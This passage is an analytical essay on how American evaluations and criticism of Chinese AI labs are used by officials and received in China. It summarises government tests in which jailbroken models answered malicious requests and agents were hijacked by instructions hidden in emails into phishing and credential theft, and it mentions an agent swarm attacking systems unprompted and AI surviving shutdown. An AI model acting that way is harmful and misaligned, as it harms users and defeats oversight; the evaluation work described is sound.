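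The first large result came on September 30, 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.

Two of the findings were about safety. CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, which means it worded requests so that a model would ignore its safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tried to hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as emails. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than those built on leading American models.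 In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The rest was about competition and politics. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

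In the official announcement of the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the test an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI." He said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI had tested one Chinese company, but Lutnick drew a conclusion about foreign AI in general, which would include French and Canadian models that CAISI had not tested. Critics fear this kind of generalization from a company to its country.

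However, Lutnick emphasized the gap in performance more than the safeguards. That gap doesn't fit well with the strong race narrative, because a country whose rival is "trailing far behind" can take more time over safety. Lutnick instead promised continued American leadership.

NIST published that statement with the DeepSeek results. CAISI's later announcements about Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 include no comparable statement, and their findings are more varied.

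| Published | Model | Capability | Safeguards and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | Much easier to jailbreak and hijack than American models |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model at its release, still behind leading American ones | No results given |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading models | No results given |
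| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Probably the best open-weight model at its release | Mixed, but apparently sturdier than other Chinese open models |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Well behind leading American models on cyber tasks | Did not prevent attempts at cyberattacks |

Two of the five evaluations gave no results on safeguards. CAISI measured Kimi K2 Thinking's abilities, popularity and censorship, which was heavy in Chinese and light in English. For V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reported abilities and cost, and this time DeepSeek did well on cost, with V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

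GLM-5.2 is the most interesting case because CAISI reported both strengths and weaknesses. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that no publicly available attack hijacked the model, and that it refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI also noted that Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own, the kind of complaint safety researchers make about developers in any country.

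CAISI tested the safeguards of the American models and GLM-5.2 differently, which makes it harder to compare the two countries. It tested the American models through their makers' online services, which include extra filters that the companies run around a model. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, and it warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safety. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from the difference between open and closed release. An official who calls it a gap between China and America would be blaming nationality for a result that an American open-weight model might share.

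CAISI (2026) evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

This record partly supports both sides of the argument. The tests can produce favorable results for a Chinese developer, as fair tests should, and most of CAISI's texts name the company and the model. But the best-known evaluation was published with a minister's claim that foreign AI is dangerous.

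### What Congress did with the tests

The House Select Committee on China had reached its view of DeepSeek five months before CAISI published anything. In its April 2025 report, "DeepSeek Unmasked", the committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and distorting answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party. It also thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation (training a model on the answers of another company's model), and said that DeepSeek appeared to run on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips now under export restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* summarizes the report.

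The committee made little use of safety testing. It relied on a test of censorship, security research on DeepSeek's phone app, company records and evidence from American AI companies. It cited one jailbreaking study, by the technology company Cisco, but as a source for a passage about where DeepSeek sends its users' data. The committee wanted broader export controls, better enforcement, limits on Chinese use of American chips in data centers abroad, and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models.

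The hard line toward China was even older. Tech Policy Press points out that both the Biden and Trump administrations had imposed export controls. Abiri quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries.

The best evidence of uptake is a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, published in November 2026 by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee. The committees had opened the inquiry in April, and the announcement, House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), gave distillation as a main concern. House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into where the models come from, how their makers train them and how companies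 acquire them.

By the end, findings about dangerous abilities were prominent. In the foreword to the report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the two Republican chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at about the level of an American model that had seemed too dangerous to release five months earlier. They add that NIST had identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

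Many safety researchers would accept those facts and share the alarm, but the chairmen plainly use them in a race narrative. They present them as part of a story about Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American networks before the government paid to remove it. They write that the models' developers "answer to Beijing", and that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to catch up while America races to build superintelligence.

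The committees' remedies also show how a safety finding can change its meaning when it reaches policymakers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American program to build open-weight models among the committees' 12 recommendations. An equally capable American open-weight model would have the same fault as Zhipu's, so a safety researcher might conclude that nobody should publish the weights of such a model. The proposal makes more sense as an answer to the committees' other worry, that American companies will come to depend on Chinese technology.

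They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to have the government evaluate Chinese models systematically. Comparing this list with the one from April 2025 gives a rough idea of what the safety findings added. The Select Committee already wanted a ban on federal purchases before CAISI had published any evaluations of Chinese models. Nineteen months later, the proposed ban also covered contractors and critical infrastructure. The findings about cyberattacks may have contributed to the expansion, but American companies had also adopted many more Chinese models by then, and the inquiry was about this adoption.

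Officials have also drawn similar conclusions from opposite findings. In April 2025 the Select Committee opened its report with an unnamed executive's estimate that China was only about three months behind. In September Lutnick announced that DeepSeek trailed far behind. In November 2026 the two chairmen warned that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Each cited the size of the gap as a reason for Americans to avoid Chinese AI or build more of their own. The estimates probably didn't produce these conclusions, since the conclusions stayed similar when the estimates changed.

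They may still make it more persuasive. A member of Congress who has no opinion on Chinese AI could dismiss a warning about Huawei as old news but take a warning about cyber exploits seriously. The foreword shows that the chairmen thought the findings worth including, but not whether the findings changed anyone's mind.

Others have used the same kind of finding to argue for testing. In a June 2026 letter to the administration about CAISI, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited the DeepSeek evaluation and argued that America's capacity to evaluate and monitor advanced AI would only become more important (Budd, 2026). Congressman Ro Khanna, a Democrat, cited the Kimi K3 assessment in a letter to the Commerce Department about CAISI (Khanna, 2026).

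Outside Congress, MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argues that the government should handle the risk from Chinese models as it would from any model, through mandatory safety tests. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, rejects both banning advanced Chinese models and ignoring their risks. Rules like MacCarthy's would also bind American developers, while many people who invoke the race want the opposite.

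American politicians therefore do use findings about Chinese AI developers, and this evidence bears on the question much more directly than the export controls do. But it is not quite the case that worries opponents of such criticism, because the findings in the congressional foreword came from a government agency and an American AI developer that competes with Zhipu. The same readers might trust an independent researcher's report more, or they might never hear of it. The findings were also mostly about what a model can do, and a hawk can make less use of a complaint that a company skipped its risk tests than of a demonstration that its model can break into computers.

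### What a survey experiment found

Unlike congressional documents, an experiment can separate cause from coincidence. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults and included an experiment on messages about an AI arms race. The paper discloses that one of its funders was Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, so money from the same source supported both this research and CSET.

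Everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter with the results, describes what happened next. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

- A nationalist article argued that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
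- An article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning about war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, possibly through common safety standards for AI, even if America had to give up some advantages.

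On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), and 29% of those who favored cooperation also favored more military investment. Many Americans evidently did not see a choice between the two, though anyone who thinks in terms of a security dilemma would.

The nationalist article made little difference to either answer. Only the article that quoted Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. GovAI also found that readers of the Musk article were more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives.

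The result offers only limited reassurance to people who want to criticize Chinese labs. An article that openly called for beating China barely moved opinion, which might suggest that a report on a company's missing risk tests would move it even less. But the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured what the nationalist article added to a race story, not the effect of the race story itself. People who had just read about an arms race may have had little room left to become more hawkish.

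The sample was also too small to detect modest effects. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is about evenly split, a study that compares two groups needs roughly

*n* = 3.92 / *d*²

people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d*, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the 2,000 participants were split evenly into four groups, each had about 500. A study of that size would often miss a difference of less than nine percentage points. The participants answered on a scale of agreement, so the figure is only a guide, but a real shift of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed.

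The one clear result needs some caution too. Three articles and two questions give six comparisons with the control group. If none of the articles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Oddly, the article quoting Musk showed an effect, but the one quoting Hawking, which gave the same warning about war, did not. The difference may be due to the choice of speaker, the appeal to humanity, or chance.

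Another part of the survey is more relevant to the effect of safety findings, because it asked what Americans believed about Chinese AI. Some respondents rated American AI research and others rated China's. 46% rated American research "best in the world" (10%) or "above average" (36%), compared with 52% for Chinese research (7% and 45%). The public thus leaned slightly towards thinking China was ahead.

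GovAI warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions, and recommended studying how accurate information about them affects opinion. Tests of Chinese models provide such information. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek lagged behind might calm someone who feared that China was winning, but the finding that Zhipu's model could build cyber exploits might frighten the same person.

Respondents also rated how likely the two countries were to cooperate on various problems. The average likelihood was highest, 48%, for making AI systems' values match human ones, and lowest, 40%, for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. The gap is small, but it suggests a report on a Chinese lab's safety practices might discourage cooperation less than one on censorship or spying. CAISI and the congressional committees have put both subjects in the same reports, so readers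 rarely see safety findings alone.

Zhang and Dafoe did not test criticism of a company, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of such criticism. It also predates ChatGPT, DeepSeek's R1 and most of the events that made Chinese AI a political subject. Americans have since heard years of talk about a race and may react differently, either because one more message adds little or because they now know what conclusion they are supposed to draw.

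Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by showing people a short article about a company that released a powerful model without a safety report, and randomly varying whether the company was Chinese or American. Some versions of the Chinese article could name only the company, while others blamed "China" or added that an American company had done the same. Everyone would then answer questions about faster American development, export controls and an agreement with China to slow down. A control group would read about something unrelated, to show whether the articles raised general worry about AI as well as hostility to China.

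By the formula above, detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,570 people in each group, and a two-point difference about 9,800. The smaller effect is worth looking for because people who worry about criticism expect the harm to build up over many reports rather than come from a single article.

Even a large, careful survey of the public would leave out the readers who matter most for policy, members of Congress and their staff. The House committees based their 2026 report on company documents, classified briefings and private meetings with AI developers and security executives. Members and staff know far more about China policy than the average respondent and have firmer views on it, so they could still cite a finding to help justify a bill even if it barely changes public opinion.

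## How has Western criticism been received in China?

American complaints about Chinese AI can start a spiral of distrust only if people in China see them as hostile and change their behavior in response. The best-documented Chinese reaction followed a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow down. He warned about safety, but also criticized China's government and asked for tougher restrictions on it. Chinese officials, newspapers and engineers responded within days, mostly in anger.

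### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to in the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident." Amodei wanted independent evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible."

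Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centers outside the country. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

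The passage closest to a criticism of Chinese developers appears in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Amodei agreed with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world. He wrote that "CCP-associated projects" would run alignment risks that "US companies are carefully preventing," and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. He would therefore let democracies slow down by no more than their lead. He was describing Chinese projects as a group and named no company or model.

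Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China," which Shultz (2026) noted with some derision in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. But Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

### The official replies

China's foreign ministry replied on September 14, two days after the essay appeared. Asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American national security, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that everyone should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder its governance (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He did not address Amodei's proposals on testing and evaluators.

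The evidence for a possible second official reply is poor. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony in AI. But according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarizes the Global Times report, the ministry was rejecting American accusations that Chinese companies had distilled US models on an industrial scale. Stan may have reported a statement about distillation as a reply to the essay.

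State newspapers were much harsher than the foreign ministry. In an editorial, the Global Times, a state-run tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said the essay's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial also made a safety argument against the United States, warning that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

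Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) (roughly, "Targeting Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script") had made a similar attack a day earlier. It described the essay as an apparent call to end *neijuan* (exhausting, pointless competition) and said the essay had torn the disguise off some people in American technology.

The experts in the Global Times report made more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy commentator, found the essay contradictory because Amodei accepted that slowing AI would need China's cooperation but also wanted to cut China off from chips, computing power and models to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted restrictions partly because Chinese open models were competing with Anthropic's products. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei,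 said that a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations, and that this raises its value to investors.

These replies show what Chinese state media wanted readers to think, which may differ from what officials concluded in private. The Global Times chose the experts, and an American executive who wanted to hold China back clearly served its purposes. Xiang's objection is still serious, because it would occur to anyone deciding whether to negotiate.

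### Why Chinese engineers were angry

The most striking reaction came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, rather than from the state. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) translates parts of his September 13 blog post. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run quickly on chips, and expected AI to match his work within a year. He imagined two futures. In one, which he called communism, AI greatly improves everyone's standard of living. In the other, named after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies keep the most advanced AI and everyone else has to use feeble versions.

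Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share their best AI. He wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted he was being dramatic. He gave this as a reason for joining and staying at DeepSeek, since it publishes its models.

Liu's post passed 100,000 views in two days, according to the South Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"*. Several prominent Chinese outlets covered it sympathetically, including the state-owned Yicai. Comments on sites popular with Chinese technologists were overwhelmingly supportive, and some people called Anthropic "techno-fascist." DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. In a second post, Liu wrote that he had not meant to attack Anthropic and that the views were only his own.

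Liu's comparison comes close to the highest level of enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*, at which a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. He also used fear of an American company's success as a reason to help build a competitor, which shows how enmity could make a race worse.

But the post is weak evidence that criticism of China caused the enmity. In the passages Zhang translates, Liu does not mention Amodei's essay, which had appeared only a day earlier. He objects to a few companies keeping advanced AI for themselves, a complaint that an American engineer could also make. He also says this view led him to choose DeepSeek, so at least part of it is older than the essay. He says he keeps working on AI that will replace him because other companies' models would improve even if he stopped.

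Zhang gives a broader explanation for the anger. Chinese technologists grew up in an international profession and thought they shared ideals and business interests with their American counterparts. They are now finding out that some Americans really believe they are fighting a new Cold War. Zhang finds it especially worrying that the people in China with the closest contact with American AI developers are coming to think those developers are driven only by anti-Chinese ideology.

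According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing make a different mistake. They explain American behavior by looking at balance sheets and opinion polls, search for evidence of a coordinated plot against China, and often overlook Americans' sincere convictions and disagreements with each other. Zhang once told a Chinese attendee at a machine learning conference that Amodei believes democracy is better than authoritarianism and AI brings national power, so democracies should dominate AI. The attendee found this explanation almost too simple to believe.

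If Zhang is right, safety researchers cannot rely on good intentions to protect them from suspicion. An analyst who expects a plot may treat a nonprofit's report on a Chinese lab as part of it, particularly if the nonprofit shares a funder with the American lab it praises. However, Zhang relies on wide reading and personal contacts, not a survey of Chinese engineers. People who comment under a viral post are also likely to be angrier than those who don't.

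Resentment had been building for at least a year. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist and AI researcher, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and said one reason was Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation," according to the newsletter Asiabits. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper urging the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic also supported safety talks with Chinese experts and argued that a large lead would help those talks. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and said it should have called for dialogue.

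In July, TMTPost's commentary *异教徒Anthropic，与全世界结仇* ("Anthropic the Heretic Has Made Enemies of the Whole World") already ranked Anthropic as the most disliked AI company of 2026. It reports that in late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28 million exchanges with Claude, its AI model. According to the commentary, Alibaba responded by classifying Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as high-risk software and having all its staff uninstall it, and users discovered that Claude Code contained a hidden system for identifying and blocking people in China.

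Most of these grievances are unrelated to criticism of safety testing. For example, a Chinese programmer who has lost access to a useful tool has a practical reason to dislike the company that blocked it.

### What provoked the reaction

Amodei's essay is a poor test of how people in China would receive a complaint about one lab's safety practices, because it combined several kinds of statements. The reported replies focused on some of these and did not address others.

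| What Amodei wrote | Kind of statement | Reported reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies are preventing | About companies as a group | Little direct reply |
| A Chinese lead would pose grave danger | About China as a country | The foreign ministry objected to fear-mongering, and Xiang called the rhetoric groundless |
| Deny China chips and widen America's lead | Request for a policy | The Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook |
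| Slow AI worldwide with China's cooperation | Request for a policy | Xiang thought that it contradicted the restrictions |

The criticism in the first row most resembles what safety researchers do, and it drew the least response. Chinese readers probably had bigger things to object to, though it could also be that they do not much mind hearing that their companies are careless. An essay that asked for nothing and criticized only Moonshot's testing would have given the Global Times less to attack, but it might still have annoyed people at Moonshot.

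Amodei was also an unusual critic because he runs a company that competes with Chinese developers and cited a US cabinet member in support of his view. Chinese readers could reasonably take the essay as a sign of what powerful Americans wanted. A university researcher who publishes test results doesn't have a competing product and usually can't cite a cabinet member for support.

An earlier exchange came somewhat closer to criticism of a single lab. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Schneider (February 2025) interviewed Amodei about DeepSeek's willingness to generate information about biological weapons. This was a safety complaint about a named developer, though the interview also covered export controls and the theft of AI secrets. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* quotes a Chinese summary that seems to be about the interview. The summary describes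 Amodei as seeing conversations between the two sides as gestures of Western goodwill. This response was cool, but much milder than the one in 2026.

Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* describes how leading Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors reacted in WeChat groups to Amodei's article on DeepSeek and chip restrictions. Many thought Amodei was not entirely wrong, but that the article was small-minded and left out important facts. One engineer complained that Amodei, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang were all calling for restrictions on Chinese AI.

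The shift from these mild replies to the furious ones of 2026 is consistent with hostility building up as criticism is repeated. But in the meantime Anthropic had blocked Chinese users and accused several Chinese companies of distillation, and the later replies came from different people, so this comparison can't show how much of the change was due to rhetoric.

### Other reasons to doubt the warnings

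Many people in China would have been skeptical of Amodei's warning even without the hostile passages, partly because they have confidence in the state. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo describes American computer scientists who fear an AI that nobody can stop. She suggests that Beijing could simply pull the plug, black out the internet and round up whoever was responsible. Predictions of an AI apocalypse also feel remote and Western to many people in China.

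Someone who thinks this way doubts that the danger exists, which is different from distrusting the person who warns of it. More polite wording would not persuade them, but evidence might, such as a demonstration that copies of an AI system could survive an attempted shutdown.

The other reason is money. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares, at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Anthropic had also committed to buying computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. A Chinese researcher quoted in the article argued that stricter testing and auditing rules would hurt smaller companies more than established ones, which can afford to comply.

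Americans made the same accusation. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the proposal "regulatory capture," and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei wanted to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. The Global Times quoted both, so part of the Chinese case against Amodei came from Americans. Sacks, at least, is very unlikely to have been acting out of loyalty to Beijing.

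Independent safety researchers do not sell a competing model, so they are less open than Amodei to suspicion of commercial motives. They lose this advantage when they repeat an American lab's accusations against its Chinese competitors without checking them.

### The talks continued

Western criticism of Chinese AI developers did not prevent the US and Chinese governments from agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI in 2026, after President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing. By mid-September, the governments were planning to discuss the safety risks of the most advanced models, and the two presidents were due to meet again in Washington on September 24. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged both governments to use the dialogue to consider slowing AI development.

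The anger over the essay did not stop the two sides from talking. In September they held a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and in November they had a further exchange at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen. Some Chinese labs also took safety steps late in the year.

People close to the Chinese government were asking for more contact even in the week of the harshest editorials. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, told a security conference in Beijing on September 15 that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes both Cui and the foreign ministry's rebuke. The two are compatible, since a government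 can resent an American executive and still want a way to call Washington when an AI system causes an accident.

Trump, who is far more powerful than Amodei, said in the same week that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted to keep America ahead. The talks survived that provocation too, so a nonprofit's bad review of one lab is unlikely to end them.

This evidence has limits. The governments had planned the September talks before Amodei published anything, and diplomats rarely cancel a presidential summit over an essay. The Associated Press suggested that any agreements might be superficial. Criticism might have weakened the results, and nobody can know how the talks would have gone without it. An incident channel also needs much less trust than an agreement to slow down, because each side can use it while assuming the worst of the other.

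### Harm to Chinese advocates of safety

The more plausible harm is to people inside China who want stricter rules. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, has reported that American talk of an AI race made work harder for Chinese advocates of guardrails. If officials in Beijing associate safety with an American plan to hold China back, a Chinese researcher who asks for slower development may seem to be working for the United States. Bill Drexel described a similar difficulty in Washington, where praise for Chinese AI rules could look like helping the Communist Party.

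Xiao, who also suspected Amodei of protecting Anthropic's market, makes a similar argument in *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao thinks the race narrative makes cooperation politically difficult because anyone who proposes it appears to concede an advantage. It also leads policymakers to interpret even precautions as strategic moves. Chinese officials could, for example, see a proposal for safety testing as a way to slow their companies down.

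Xiao suggests starting with modest steps. The two countries could exchange methods for evaluating AI safety, rehearse their responses to a system failure, agree on terminology and set up ways to communicate about incidents. Exchanging evaluation methods would be difficult if nobody could mention the weaknesses of a Chinese model, because experts who share ways of testing safeguards must at some point discuss safeguards that failed.

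Sacks and Xiao both object to describing AI as a contest between nations, and neither discusses criticism of a company. A report that a lab skipped its risk tests could even help a Chinese regulator who wants to make the tests compulsory, though probably only if the regulator can cite it without seeming to take America's side. In the same Associated Press story, Samm Sacks argues that Trump and Xi could make a difference, even without a formal agreement, by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. That would give people in China political cover to talk about the risks from Chinese models.

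### Research on foreign shaming

Political scientists have studied the related question of how people respond when foreigners criticize their country's human rights record. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones has run survey experiments in China to test whether reading about foreign criticism changes how respondents judge conditions in their own country. His *Hostile Forces* (2022) combines these experiments with interviews and a study of state media.

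Gruffydd-Jones finds that criticism can make readers more inclined to defend conditions in China when it comes from a geopolitical rival, especially the United States, and looks like an attack on China as a whole. This is less likely when the critic is harder to portray as an enemy. The Communist Party takes advantage of this effect, often publicizing foreign criticism that it can present as hostile instead of censoring it.

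In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Rochelle Terman argues that governments, too, may defy their critics because leaders can win support at home by standing up to a foreign rival, even if the rival's criticism is accurate. Terman and Erik Voeten earlier studied the Universal Periodic Review, a United Nations process in which governments make recommendations about one another's human rights records. Governments were gentler with their strategic partners, but the government under review accepted partners' recommendations more often than similar ones from countries with weaker ties. Accepting a recommendation is easy, so this does not show that the government then acted on it.

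Parts of this research probably apply to AI companies. An American who criticizes a Chinese lab comes from the rival country, whatever they think of the rivalry. Many people in China are proud of DeepSeek and may hear an attack on it as an attack on China. State media can also choose which criticism to publicize. They would find the commerce secretary's statement about "adversary AI," which NIST published with its DeepSeek tests, much more useful than a table of jailbreaking results.

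Other parts of these findings may not apply to criticism of AI developers. Unlike criticism of China's human rights record, a report that one model is easy to jailbreak challenges an engineering team's work rather than the party's right to rule. Chinese customers also have their own reasons to want the flaw fixed. The experiments measured the opinions of ordinary citizens, who do not decide how a lab tests its models. Those who do may publicly express resentment of an American report but fix the flaw anyway, particularly if they want to sell to foreign companies that have read it.

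*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a 2026 reader's letter in The Straits Times, mentions a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. The letter's writer, a freelance policy adviser, applies this finding mainly to Western countries. If it also holds for Chinese readers, state media articles that portray Anthropic as hostile could make them less willing to work with Americans.

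Nobody appears to have tested how people in China react to the same safety complaint about a Chinese lab when it comes from an American official, an American university or a Chinese university. The shaming research suggests that the American official would get the worst reception. It is less informative about the American university, because a researcher who publishes equally critical reports on American labs is not the kind of rival that Gruffydd-Jones and Terman had in mind.

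## Would silence about Chinese labs be a double standard?

The charge that silence about Chinese labs is a double standard rests on an argument with five steps:

1. The danger of a model does not depend on its maker's nationality. An open-weight model that helps someone build a biological weapon is as bad from Hangzhou as from San Francisco.
2. Safety researchers publicly grade American labs on their testing and safeguards, because they think publicity makes the labs more careful.
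3. By the same measures, Chinese labs mostly do worse.
4. Leaving them out therefore treats like cases differently, which is inconsistent unless the critics have a good reason.
5. Readers notice the omission and trust the critics less, including on American labs.

Few people dispute the first two steps. The third is a factual claim that was easier to defend in September 2026 than in December. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, because some reasons for treating the labs differently are respectable.

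### The record up to September 2026

The broadest measurement comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story, gives the main results:

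| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases apparently had some disclosure, but no result that the researchers could match to the model. The 3.6% figure favors the companies slightly more than some retellings suggest. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, describes it as the share of releases accompanied by a safety report, but most of the 31 results came out after launch.

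In other ways the figure makes the companies look worse than they may be. It counts every release equally. If a company published a model in ten sizes and tested only the largest, it would score 10%, even though it had tested the most capable one. The count also starts in 2021, when safety reports were rare in any country. SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies, so its numbers can't show how far those companies trail American ones. Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results.

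DeepSeek's V3.2 is a clearer case, because it was a leading model from a leading lab. When DeepSeek published its weights in late 2025, it documented no safety testing. An anonymous source has claimed that DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous abilities but doesn't disclose it. Outsiders can't check this, and undisclosed tests don't help them decide how to use a model. At that time, none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy committing them to particular tests and to precautions if a model fails them, though Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, had published a detailed one.

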